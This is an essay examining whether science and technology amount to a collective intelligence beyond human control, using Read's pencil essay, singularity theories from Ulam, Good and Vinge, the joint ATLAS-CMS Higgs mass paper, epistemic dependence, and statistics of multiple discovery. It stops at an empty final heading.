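# Whether science and technology form a collective intelligence that no individual controls

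## The claim and the four questions that test it

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Science and technology depend on it. Making a vaccine or a microchip takes thousands of people who never meet, as well as instruments and institutions that outlast them. Some writers go further and describe these people, institutions and machines together as one large intelligence that no person understands or directs. A few conclude that the technological singularity, a break in human history that most people who use the term expect in the future, has already partly happened. Each of these claims combines several statements, some of which may be true and others false.

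### What a pencil shows

Leonard Read's *I, Pencil* (1958) is a familiar illustration of the claim. Read, who had founded an American free-market institute, wrote the essay in the voice of a pencil describing its ancestry. Loggers cut the cedar in northern California and Oregon, and a mill in San Leandro turns it into slats. The graphite comes from Ceylon, the clay from Mississippi, and the pumice in the eraser from Italy. These trades depend on the people who make the saws, ships and rails, and on the people who grow the loggers' coffee. Read concluded that nobody knows how to make a pencil, although American factories then made about one and a half billion a year. He added that no "master mind" directs the millions of people who contribute.

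He was right that nobody knows how to make a pencil, if that means starting from standing timber and unmined ore. But plenty of people in a pencil factory can make one from bought slats, graphite and glue. By the first standard nobody can make a sandwich either, so dispersed knowledge is far too common to be a distinguishing sign of a mind.

Read also noticed that the miner, the chemist and the company president do their jobs for the goods their wages will buy, not because they want a pencil. This is only weak evidence against a collective mind, because a nerve cell also has no goals concerning the thoughts it helps to produce. Evidence for a collective mind would be a goal visible in the behavior of the whole that the members' own goals do not explain.

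The US government has at times regulated pencil makers and allocated their materials, so it is hard to infer from the missing master mind that nobody is in charge. In 1934 federal officials approved an industry-wide code, the *Code of Fair Competition for the Wood Cased Lead Pencil Manufacturing Industry*. In 1942 President Roosevelt set up the War Production Board to allocate scarce materials. With metal going to the war, manufacturers replaced the ferrule, the brass sleeve that holds the eraser, with plastic or cardboard, and they went back to metal soon after Japan surrendered, according to a collector's history, Brand Name Pencils' *Paper or plastic*. Some years later the National Production Authority put pencils on its defense priority list and allotted their makers enough copper for the brass, as Time's *Metals Penciled In* reported.

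Presumably no official at either agency could have made a pencil in Read's demanding sense. They only needed to know that ferrules are made with brass and that brass contains copper. Read would have answered that such meddling gives people worse pencils, and the quick disappearance of the cardboard ferrule supports him. But in arguing that officials should not redirect an industry, he would be granting that they can.

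### Aggregates, divided tasks and group agents

People use "collective intelligence" for at least three different arrangements. The simplest is an aggregate of judgments. For example, a hundred visitors to a fair guess the number of beans in a jar, and somebody averages their guesses. If the guesses err independently, with a typical error of *s*, the average of *n* guesses has a typical error of *s*/√*n*, so the average of a hundred guesses has about a tenth of the error of a single guess. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the guessers share. The visitors need not talk to each other, and the group does no thinking beyond the averaging.

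Distributed cognition is a different arrangement, in which several people and instruments share a task of reasoning or measurement and none does all of it. In a land survey, one person holds the staff, another reads the angle and a third works out the distance. The map depends on how these tasks fit together, so adding more staff-holders would not improve it, and a mistake in one task can spoil it.

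A group agent does more than add up its members' actions. It forms beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them, unlike a crowd guessing the number of beans in a jar. Ordinary voting can produce such a group. Suppose three directors agree that their company should build a plant if, and only if, demand is rising and the cost is acceptable. Anna accepts both premises. Ben thinks demand is rising but the cost is too high. Carla thinks the cost is fine but demand is flat. Two of the three accept each premise, so a board that votes on the premises and then follows the logic will build the plant, although only Anna believes it should. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The board now holds a position that most of its members reject, and if it sticks to that position in later decisions, it makes some sense to treat it as an agent.

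An argument can easily move from one of these arrangements to another. A scientist wrote *The other superintelligence* just after attending the European Space Agency's Living Planet Symposium, where more than 6,500 people presented work on observing the Earth. The paper argues that countries and cultures are intelligent agents, because they form goals and act, and no reasonable definition of an agent seems to exclude them. It adds that a country is more intelligent than any person in it because it contains many people, and concludes that superintelligence already exists and is already in control.

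The middle step fails as it stands because a group, such as a queue at a bus stop, is not necessarily cleverer than its cleverest member. The step needs evidence that the way the group is organized makes it cleverer. The argument about control has a different defect, which is that it makes its claim true by definition. According to the essay, no individual can stop a country, and even a charismatic leader like Hitler could start a war only together with his followers. By that reasoning, anyone who succeeds in redirecting a country no longer counts as an individual. The remaining claim is that people steer countries by acting together, which is hardly a loss of human control.

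The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a more careful concept in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence* gives his definition as a system of many smaller intellects whose performance, over a wide range of very general fields, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Present-day science is itself a current system, so it cannot meet this definition. Bostrom grants that humanity today might come close if the baseline were humanity in the Pleistocene. Whether something is "already superintelligent" therefore depends on the baseline, which anyone making the claim should state.

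Existing organizations also have uneven abilities. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. It also suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to find general relativity where Einstein succeeded. This is an untested thought experiment, but it illustrates how adding people may not help with a problem that can't be broken into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. The store reacts at the speed of one employee, because any extra intelligence the company has went into its procedures months or years earlier.

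Bostrom's definition sets no minimum degree of unity and doesn't mention goals, though the larger claim needs both. Bostrom allows for systems ranging from a loose collection of minds to a single integrated mind, and either could qualify. So could a system whose parts pursued conflicting goals or had no common goal. Evidence that science performs superbly is therefore not, by itself, evidence that science has goals.

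### Not understanding a process and not being able to stop it

Nobody disputes that individual understanding has limits. John von Neumann, one of the most versatile mathematicians of the twentieth century, complained in a late article that no one could any longer have more than a passing knowledge of more than a third of pure mathematics. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recorded the remark in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). No one can survey all of science if von Neumann could not survey his own field.

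People may be able to stop a system that none of them understands. A driver who has no idea how an engine works can still turn it off. People can also understand a process and be unable to stop it. In a bank run, every depositor may understand that the bank will fail if everyone withdraws, but still be unable to prevent it, because a depositor who stayed out of the queue would only lose his savings. A central bank can end the run in an afternoon by lending the bank enough cash.

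The bank run also illustrates the difference between individual and collective control. Individual control is one identifiable person's power to stop or redirect a process. Collective control is the same power held by people acting through a profession, company, state or treaty. The depositor has no individual control over the run, while the central bank exercises collective control. The distinction can be harder to see with officeholders. The president of a pencil company can close a factory with a signature, but only because managers, banks and courts honor it, so his power is collective even though one person uses it.

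The claim that no individual controls technology is modest, and close to obvious for anything large. A strong claim would be that people don't control it even together. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul defended something near the strong claim when he argued that technique, his word for all methods chosen for their efficiency, directs itself. Much writing on the subject proves the modest claim and then treats the strong one as proved.

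### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/*x* does at zero. The word entered discussions of technology through the same obituary of von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. He paraphrased the conversation in a single sentence, which does not mention intelligent machines. Just before that, he mentioned von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in science.

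Fast growth alone does not produce a singularity. Output that doubles every ten years grows by larger and larger amounts but is still finite at every date. If instead the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, the intervals add up to twenty years, and the curve has no finite value at year twenty. Near an "essential" singularity, a function does not approach any single value, not even infinity. It is hard to tell whether Ulam meant the technical term or just liked the sound of it.

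In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His argument has a gap that later authors have debated, because the ability to design a better successor does not guarantee that each improvement comes as easily as the last. If every step is much harder than the one before, the sequence can slow down.

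Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, emphasized prediction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), describing the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". He had noticed that writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly could no longer see more than a few decades ahead, whereas earlier writers had been free to imagine galactic empires. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to cause the singularity some time between 2005 and 2030, and he thought von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress.

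One of the routes Vinge listed comes very close to the claim about science and technology. He wrote that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. He offered Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, as a sign of this potential, and credited its "group mind" with helping administrators keep computer systems running that would otherwise have collapsed under their own complexity. He thought the Internet might bring on the singularity before anything else did, but he did not write that the network had already woken up.

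The meaning of "the singularity has partly happened" depends on which of these sources we follow. In Ulam's sense, it means that technology and ways of life change faster than they used to. This can be partly true, and we can check it by measuring rates of change, but faster change does not show that a singularity lies ahead, let alone that we have passed one. In Good's sense, it means that intelligent systems have begun to improve the means of making intelligent systems. This can also be partly true, with machines doing some of the design work and people the rest, but that may not lead to an intelligence explosion.

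The reading from Vinge is hard to pin down because whether the future is predictable depends on who is predicting. A farmer in 1700 could not have foreseen the present, so for him the singularity has happened, and by that standard it has happened many times. If we keep Vinge's condition that superhuman intelligence must be the cause, the claim is much harder to establish, because someone would have to show that the network and its users already act as one superhuman entity. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's claim that the singularity lies in the past needs the same scrutiny as claims that it lies in the future, starting with which singularity he means.

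### The four questions

The first question, about *capacity*, is whether the group does something that no member can do alone. To answer yes, we need a definite result, such as a measurement or a working device, and a reason why no member could have reached it alone. Making pencils from raw materials qualifies. The answer is no if the group only finished sooner than one competent person would have.

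The question of *unity* is whether the whole acts as one agent. It does only if the group has beliefs or goals that guide its actions, that survive a change of members, and that the members' separate aims do not explain. When metal for ferrules ran short during the war, pencil manufacturers switched to cardboard and plastic and kept producing pencils. Each firm wanted to keep selling pencils and faced the same shortage, which is enough to explain the switch. The answer is therefore no, even though the industry looked from a distance like a single agent solving a problem.

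The question of *control* is whether anyone could stop or redirect the process, answered separately for individuals and for collectives. The answer is yes if one can name the person or body and the step that would do it, and the evidence is best when someone has taken that step. The answer is no if people with the motive and the authority tried and the process continued, or if no body has power over enough of the participants to matter. A lack of attempts does not prove either answer. Vinge gave the standard argument for no. He argued that even if every government feared superhuman machines, each advance would bring such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. This argument depends on rivalry, so it is weaker wherever rivals can monitor and bind one another. Vinge also softened it by adding that "we are the initiators" and can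 still choose the starting conditions.

The last question, *acceleration*, is whether growth feeds on itself. It does if the products of the process speed up further progress enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of each step. It does not if the growth depends on an outside source, such as a larger budget, and would stop without it. Feedback can also vary in strength. A steady doubling time and a shrinking one both involve feedback, but only the shrinking one can lead to a singularity. Engineers have surely used pencils to sketch better pencil machines, so pencil-making has a feedback loop too, but nobody would expect it to speed up the industry.

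## The Higgs boson measurement: knowledge that no single scientist holds

A measurement is only worth having if somebody has grounds to believe it, whereas a pencil writes even if nobody understands how to make one. In 2015 two teams jointly published a measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson, the particle that physicists use to explain why other elementary particles have mass. The paper had 5,154 authors, and none of them could have vouched for all of it from personal knowledge.

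### How two teams weighed a particle

The teams, ATLAS and CMS, each run a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometer ring near Geneva where CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collides protons. A Higgs boson breaks up almost as soon as a collision produces it, so physicists have to work out its mass from the particles it leaves behind. *Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass in pp Collisions* (2015) used the two kinds of decay that allow the most precise mass measurement. In one, the Higgs boson turns into two photons. In the other, it turns into two Z bosons, which turn into four electrons or muons (heavier relatives of the electron).

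If the photons have energies *E*₁ and *E*₂ and fly apart at an angle θ, the particle that produced them had a mass of √(2*E*₁*E*₂(1 − cos θ)), in units where the speed of light is 1. An error of 0.1 percent in the energy scale shifts the mass by 0.1 percent, or about 0.125 GeV. (One GeV is slightly more than the mass of a proton.) That is about half of the total uncertainty the teams finally reported, so the measurement depends heavily on the people who calibrate the detectors.

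Those people set the energy scale with Z bosons, whose mass earlier experiments had established. If the Z bosons come out too heavy, the measured energies are too high. Other physicists simulate collisions to predict the shape of the peak a Higgs boson would produce in the data. Analysts then sort the real events. The photon decays gave each team several hundred Higgs events, equal to a few percent of the background. The four-particle decays gave only a few tens of events but had very little background. The measurement also needs people to build and run the detectors, and computing centers around the world. The acknowledgments include support staff without whom the detectors could not run efficiently, so even a list of 5,154 names probably leaves out some contributors.

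To get from events to a mass, the teams calculated how likely the data would be for each possible mass *m*. This likelihood, *L*, also depends on about 300 other quantities, called nuisance parameters, which the teams had to allow for although they were not trying to measure them. About a hundred describe the background in the photon decays, and most of the others stand for things like an imperfect energy scale. For every trial value of *m*, a computer adjusts all of them to fit the data as well as possible. The teams then compare the result with the best fit overall:

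Λ(*m*) = *L*(*m*, best parameters for that *m*) / *L*(best *m*, best parameters)

The ratio is 1 at the best-fit mass and falls on either side, and the faster it falls, the smaller the uncertainty. The measured mass was 125.09 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.24 GeV. Most of the uncertainty came from the small number of Higgs events.

ATLAS and CMS each measured the Higgs boson's mass in two kinds of decay, giving four results. Everything up to that point is distributed cognition. Combining the results is a bit like averaging people's guesses of the number of beans in a jar, except that more precise results count for more. Each result's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its uncertainty. The CMS photon result, with an uncertainty of 0.34 GeV, got a weight of about 40 percent, and the ATLAS photon result, with an uncertainty of 0.51 GeV, got about 19 percent.

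The two teams can check each other's results because they worked separately. Their detectors use different technologies, and they calibrated them independently, apart from relying on the same Z boson mass. In the photon decays, ATLAS measured a mass 1.3 ± 0.6 GeV above that of CMS, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce. In the four-particle decays, ATLAS came out 0.9 GeV below CMS. These differences partly cancel, so the teams' overall results differ by only 0.4 ± 0.5 GeV. The teams acknowledge that their overall results therefore agree better than their results for each type of decay. The comparison also cannot reveal an error that both teams share, such as a fault in the software packages they both used for their fits.

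A physicist who has spent years on the ATLAS photon calibration knows one part of the measurement thoroughly. She is named as an author of the whole paper, but she takes the simulations on trust from colleagues in her own team, and all of the CMS work from people she may never have met. Only 9 of the paper's 33 pages describe the research, and the rest list the contributors, according to Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015). The teams name everyone because they see no fair way to divide the credit. A 2021 paper on vaccines has since beaten the record for the number of authors, as Horizons' *A new world record for participating authors* reported.

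### Three answers to the question of who knows

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) had identified the problem thirty years earlier in *Epistemic Dependence*. His example was an experiment with 99 authors at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, which measured the lifetime of a type of short-lived particle. William Bugg, one of the physicists, told him that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then analyzed the data, and one of them spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of it. Isolating and measuring 47 events therefore took about 160 person-years, not counting the work of the other four groups.

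The experiment was clearly beyond the capacity of any single physicist. None would live long enough to do it, and there would be no point in trying, since Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years. A few of the people closest to the data drafted the article, and the team then met to argue over the analysis. Even so, many of the authors would not have known where a given number in the article came from.

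Hardwig's argument starts with ordinary trust. Suppose one person has evidence for a claim, and a second person has good reasons to think that the first has this evidence. Hardwig held that the second person then has good reasons to believe the claim, even if she could not follow the evidence. Her reasons are odd because they do not strengthen the case for the claim. But if she insisted on working everything out for herself, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

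Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Applied to the Higgs boson, Hardwig's argument is roughly this. A calibrator knows that the energy scale is right, and a simulator knows what shape the peak should have. An analyst has checked neither, but she knows that the other two know these things, and that if both are right, the mass is 125.09 GeV. A reader of the paper knows only that the analyst knows. If there is no other way to find out the mass, and knowing something requires having the evidence for it, then none of these people knows the mass.

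One response is to accept that nobody knows the mass. In a footnote, Hardwig leaves this option to any epistemologist "courageous enough" to take it, calling it unattractive without refuting it. It is hard to accept, because by the same standard people would not know their own date of birth. Another response is that the analyst does know the mass, on trust, without having all the evidence. Or perhaps the group knows it, so its members may say "we know" but not "I know". This preserves the old idea that a knower must have the evidence, but it means the knower is not a person. Hardwig lets his readers choose between these last two responses.

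John Hardwig emphasized in a 1991 paper on trust that knowledge no single scientist holds depends on colleagues' honesty as well as their competence. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, say that trust turns distributed research into knowledge, and Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, proposes how trust can justify a belief well enough for it to count as knowledge. Trust seems to be enough for the Higgs boson measurement. An ATLAS physicist can't inspect every part of CMS, but she can see that CMS found nearly the same mass with a different detector, which is a better reason for trust than anybody's reputation.

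### Whether the collaboration itself is a knower

The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina, in *How Superorganisms Change*, gave the group a larger role than Hardwig had. She studied experiments at CERN and compared them to superorganisms, a term biologists use for colonies of ants or bees. In her account, physicists coordinate without a central hierarchy issuing commands, largely because running the detector requires certain tasks at certain times. To get results, the participating institutes have to become a "collective epistemic subject", a knower made of many people. She went further in her 1999 book *Epistemic Cultures*. Uygun Tunç (2023), in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, quotes her as writing that the experiment's continual conversation with itself replaces the individual knower and amounts to "a sort of consciousness".

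Knorr-Cetina took the long author lists as evidence that the individual becomes an element of a larger unit. The difficulty of sharing out credit explains the lists at least as well. She also saw that the comparison with insects has limits, because a physicist, unlike a honeybee, can survive outside the group and may well earn more in industry. When she wrote, the collaborations had no legal framework for acting against members who failed to do their part.

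The Higgs measurement raises another difficulty for the idea of a single collective knower. The result is credible partly because ATLAS and CMS worked separately. If the teams had merged and shared one calibration from the beginning, their agreement would have been much weaker evidence, so greater unity would have made the group less reliable.

Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, accepted much of Knorr-Cetina's description but rejected her conclusion. He had observed a particle accelerator at Indiana University, and he thought a system of people, detectors and computers was gathering the data there, so it was a mistake to ask who was gathering it. But a system can carry out a cognitive task without knowing anything. A person with a pocket calculator can work out a tax bill without the two of them forming a third party that knows the total. In *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed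 Cognitive Systems*, Giere (2004) denied that there is a straightforward fact about whether such systems have knowledge or minds. He thought the issue was which theory best serves the study of science, and his own theory attributed agency and responsibility only to the people in the system.

Giere also recommended impersonal phrases such as "this experiment has shown that", and Uygun Tunç concludes that Giere abolished the knower. That may be too harsh, since such phrases can report what people have found. Vaesen, by contrast, complained in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition* that Giere was still modeling the group on an individual mind. Giere answered in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* that scientific thinking extends beyond human beings but remains centered on them.

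Another philosopher, Alexander Bird, argues that a group can know something none of its members knows, and he applies this to science as a whole. Uygun Tunç discusses Bird's example of a two-person team. One researcher establishes that *p* is true, and the other that *p* implies *q*. The two have never spoken, but an assistant publishes *q* by prior arrangement. Bird says that only the team knows *q*. Uygun Tunç replies that the story would be the same if one of the researchers were dead, so it is unclear what makes them a team. She adds that Bird cannot distinguish a working scientific community from contributors who died long ago.

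Orestis Palermos avoids this problem by requiring a group's members to interact continuously and in both directions. ATLAS would probably meet that condition, though science as a whole probably would not. Jennifer Lackey objects more generally that it would be irrational for a group to assert something none of its members knows. Uygun Tunç proposes that collaborations produce knowledge while individuals possess it, and she thinks experts can possess it without merely taking their colleagues' word for it.

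ATLAS has some of the unity of a group agent, because it adopts positions as a group. For the joint paper, it adopted CMS's more flexible treatment of the photon decays, which moved its own photon result by about 0.04 GeV. Some organized groups may well be agents, as Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued, but the physicists in ATLAS joined to measure things like the Higgs mass, so their own aims are enough to explain what the group does.

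### Looking for a collective mind outside the team

In *The embers of collective intelligence in science* (2025), network scientist Petter Holme asks whether any scientific achievement belongs to scientists at large. He grants that teams write papers that no member could write alone. He doesn't think this makes scientists "neurons in a brain called science", because it happens within particular teams and not across all scientists.

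He found better candidates in the way scientists settle on concepts. Thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, relies on abstract quantities that no instrument measures directly, such as enthalpy and free energy, yet many people's contributions grew into an unusually coherent theory. Holme describes early entropy as almost a tautology, a name for whatever never decreases in a thermodynamic process. However, Rudolf Clausius, who coined the word in 1865, had defined it exactly in terms of heat and temperature. According to Holme, the importance their colleagues attached to the word pushed physicists to find meanings for it. Josiah Willard Gibbs gave entropy a mathematical form that later became basic to information theory, and Holme suspects he might never have done so without this pressure.

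The example is less collective than it looks. Holme credits the theory to steam engineers, but Gibbs introduced several of its central quantities himself, including the chemical potential. Still, no individual could have made everyone else adopt them. Holme also lists failures of the same process, such as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Scientists still do not agree on what "theory" or "model" means. Holme concludes that he sees "glimmers" of collective intelligence and far more collective stupidity. This is an informal judgment in a blog post, with no measurements to support it, and stupidity would not rule out a collective mind, since individual minds are often stupid too. Multiple discovery, in which several people independently find the same thing, would be more direct evidence that populations make discoveries.

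### A faulty cable and a canceled collider

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, very light particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed, seemed to travel faster than light. CERN had sent them about 730 kilometers through the ground to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would take about 2.4 thousandths of a second to cover that distance, and the neutrinos appeared to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner. The result, if correct, would have contradicted one of the foundations of modern physics.

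Early in 2012 the team found a badly connected fiber-optic cable in its timing system and a clock that ran at the wrong rate. Another team in the same underground laboratory timed neutrinos from CERN and found no sign that they were faster than light. OPERA's spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, and its physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned at the end of March, after members of the collaboration had called a vote of no confidence. In June CERN's research director announced that the neutrinos' speed was consistent with that of light, and OPERA corrected its paper the following month.

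Most of OPERA's physicists had no more reason to inspect that cable than an ATLAS physicist has to inspect the wiring of CMS, so the case shows how much harm the trust Hardwig describes can do. It also shows that physicists collectively control what they accept as a result. The faults had already been found before the resignations, so the resignations did not correct the error. But they fit Giere's view of responsibility, because the members held two people to account for what a large system of people and equipment had produced.

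Governments have a blunter form of control. In 1993 the US Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator in Texas, although workers had already dug part of its tunnel. In *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, Canelli (2026) recalls arriving at Fermilab, an accelerator laboratory near Chicago, as a doctoral student a few years later and finding many physicists still sad about the cancellation. Presumably they would have kept building the collider if they could have chosen. Congress was able to cancel it because Congress funded it, though no individual could have done so alone.

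Congress did not stop the search for the Higgs boson, however, and ATLAS and CMS found the particle at CERN in 2012. The acknowledgments of the 2015 paper list two American agencies among many funders. To end the search, the United States would have needed the agreement of the European countries that pay for CERN.

These countries now have to decide on a successor to the Large Hadron Collider. On May 22, 2026, the CERN Council endorsed the Future Circular Collider as its preferred next project, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Gigantic new CERN collider aims to unlock secrets of universe*. The ring would be about 90 kilometers long, cost around 15 billion Swiss francs and start operating in the mid-2040s. The Council, made up of representatives from CERN's 25 member states, does not expect to make a final decision on construction before 2028.

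Under the plan, a machine that collides electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, would run until about 2070. A much more powerful proton collider would then replace it in the same tunnel. Digging that tunnel would account for half the construction cost of the first machine, according to Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026). The Large Hadron Collider also reuses a tunnel, which CERN began building in 1983 for an earlier machine. Approval in 2028 would therefore influence what physicists can do in the 2070s.

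In.gr's *Πράσινο φως του CERN για τον διάδοχο του Μεγάλου Επιταχυντή Αδρονίων* (2026) reports that the Council's president, Costas Fountas, says both the physicists and the member states support the choice, but that some physicists call it a waste of money. Others fear that it would trap their field, because nobody can yet build the proton collider planned for the second stage. In late October 2026, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported that CERN was facing difficult negotiations over the project's cost, about 16 billion euros. The member states can still stop the project by declining to pay for it.

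## Simultaneous discoveries and lost tools: whether populations invent

Scientists and inventors have often reached the same result at about the same time without anyone arranging it, and sometimes without having heard of each other. Sociologists call this multiple discovery. The discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 was different, because ATLAS and CMS both found it after CERN had two teams look for it. If somebody else would usually have made an unarranged discovery anyway, perhaps the real inventor is the population, and the person who gets the credit is just the member who happened to be first.

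### Two telephones in one day

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They remarked that the list "could be extended considerably", as Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed* reports. Examples in Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* include calculus, natural selection and the light bulb, which has claimants in the United States, Britain and Russia. Technology writer Kevin Kelly's online essay *Progression of the Inevitable* adds three advances in chemistry, including the liquefaction of oxygen, that different people made within about a month of each other.

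The sociologist Robert Merton and his collaborator Elinor Barber later studied 264 cases of multiple discovery. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 2 had nine. Merton (1963) observed that historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had kept pointing out multiple discoveries for a century and a half, so the phenomenon had itself been discovered many times.

Two inventors filed papers for the telephone on the same day, February 14, 1876. Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent that covered sending speech by wire, and Elisha Gray, an electrical engineer, filed a caveat, a notice that he expected to apply for a patent on much the same thing. Bell was ahead by a few hours. Western Union, the telegraph company, owned the rights to Gray's invention, and its dispute with Bell's company cost millions of dollars before it ended in Bell's favor in 1879, according to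 an account by Brian Potter quoted in (Roughly) Daily.

The coincidence is less surprising because both men had been working on the same problem. Telegraph companies would pay well for a way to send several messages along one wire at once, and both men were trying to do this by giving each message its own musical pitch. Speech is a mixture of pitches, so this work had brought them close to the telephone. There is also some doubt about how independent they were. When Bell first sent a clear sentence, in March, he used a transmitter with a wire dipping into a conducting liquid, much like the one in Gray's caveat. People still dispute whether he had learned of Gray's design from the patent office.

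If Bell had given up in January, the world would probably still have had a telephone within a few years. But the telephone was not inevitable, because Bell and Gray both relied on the telegraph industry for their wires, their batteries and their reason to experiment. Without the telegraph, probably neither man would have invented it. Ogburn and Thomas allow for this dependence in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which, according to AcaWiki's summary, holds that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, although nobody can know this in advance. Bell and Gray also did not share a goal that would make them parts of one agent, since each wanted the patent for himself.

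### Kelly's technium

Merton made a stronger claim, that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person made. A scientist who reads that a rival has solved her problem will usually drop it, so a discovery may look unique only because its publication stopped everyone else. Merton supported this with the case of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left many of his results unpublished. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that other people made the same discoveries without knowing of his. The case also bears on individual control, since a scientist who keeps a result to himself may only delay when others learn it.

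We know about Cavendish's case partly because somebody kept his papers. If a scientist discovers something but loses the notebook, and nobody else makes the discovery, the case will not appear on any list. Merton's claim is also hard to test because the words "in principle" let him count any unique discovery as an interrupted multiple.

In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) uses the same kind of evidence for a much larger claim. He calls the whole interconnected system of tools, machines, institutions and ideas the "technium", and thinks it has tendencies of its own. He compares simultaneous invention to convergent evolution, in which unrelated animals arrive at similar bodies. If technology converges in the same way, he argues, rerunning history would produce the same inventions in a very similar order. Technology would then have a direction partly independent of the people who make it,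 and inventors would be "conduits" for inventions that had to happen.

Even if Kelly is right about the direction, that doesn't imply a goal, since rivers run toward the sea without wanting to get there. His evidence is also weaker than it looks. Bell and Gray lived in the same country and worked on the same problem with the same equipment, so we can infer little from their agreement about what would happen if history started again from an earlier point.

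### Blindfolded apple pickers

Derek Price, a historian of science, had an explanation of multiples that does not need inevitability. He imagined a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded people, each of whom reaches up and grabs one at random. Some hands meet on the same apple, and some apples stay on the tree. The apples stand for ideas that are ripe for discovery. If all the ideas are equally easy to find, and each has μ discoverers on average, then the share of ideas with exactly *k* discoverers is approximately

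P(*k*) = μ^*k* e^(−μ) / *k*!

This is the Poisson distribution. With as many hands as apples, μ is 1, so nobody finds about 37 percent of the ideas, exactly one person finds each of another 37 percent, and two or more people find each of the remaining 26 percent. About 42 percent of the ideas that anyone finds are therefore multiples. A historian would see many multiples and might well conclude that discoveries are inevitable, because the ideas that nobody found can't be on the historian's list.

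The psychologist Dean Simonton made chance the primary cause in a general theory of scientific creativity. In his theory, logic, genius and the spirit of the times matter mainly because they help or limit the chance combination of ideas. Kelly cites Simonton as finding that inventors are nearly interchangeable. In Price's orchard model, where apples stand for discoveries, the pickers are completely interchangeable, but many apples still go unpicked.

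Kelly could reply that people will find the remaining ideas later. If the search continues at the same rate for three generations, each idea has three discoverers on average, and only about 5 percent remain undiscovered. Under the chance model, then, most discoveries can be inevitable in the long run, but they do not follow the fixed sequence that Kelly expects. Two equally easy ideas are equally likely to come in either order, unless one depends on the other, as the telephone did on the telegraph. The order can matter a great deal, for instance if a weapon is invented before the defense against it.

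Merton's figures allow a rough check of the model. In a Poisson distribution with an average of μ discoverers per idea, the number of discoveries with three discoverers divided by the number with two is μ/3. Merton's ratio is 51/179, which gives a μ of about 0.85 and implies that people missed about 43 percent of the ideas. But with that average, a collection of this size should almost never include a discovery with nine discoverers. Merton's includes two, so some ideas must be much easier to find than others.

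Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, also found a poor fit to the Poisson distribution, using more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as multiple discoveries if they had independently displaced the same older reference, meaning that later authors cited a new paper and no longer cited the old one. The numbers of discoverers had a long tail. They still think Merton was right that discoveries arise from historical circumstances and not from individual genius. Their method can't fully establish this, because two papers may displace the same reference without containing the same idea, as when two different laboratory techniques both make an older one obsolete.

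A long tail can mean that people miss more ideas, so it does not by itself show that discoveries are inevitable. Suppose half of all ideas have 1.9 discoverers on average and the other half only 0.1. The overall average is still 1, but people miss about 53 percent of the ideas, compared with 37 percent if every idea had an average of 1. Some discoveries could be nearly certain while many others depended on luck.

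### When a leading scientist dies early

Even if others would have made a scientist's discoveries, she may influence which questions researchers in her field study. The economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by examining the fields of eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those fields and outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

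The study is good evidence that individuals alter the direction of a field, because a single death would change very little if scientists were as interchangeable as Price's apple pickers. But this influence falls well short of individual control, since a leading scientist can discourage outsiders without intending to, perhaps without noticing, and the fields carried on after their leaders died.

### Lost tools in Tasmania

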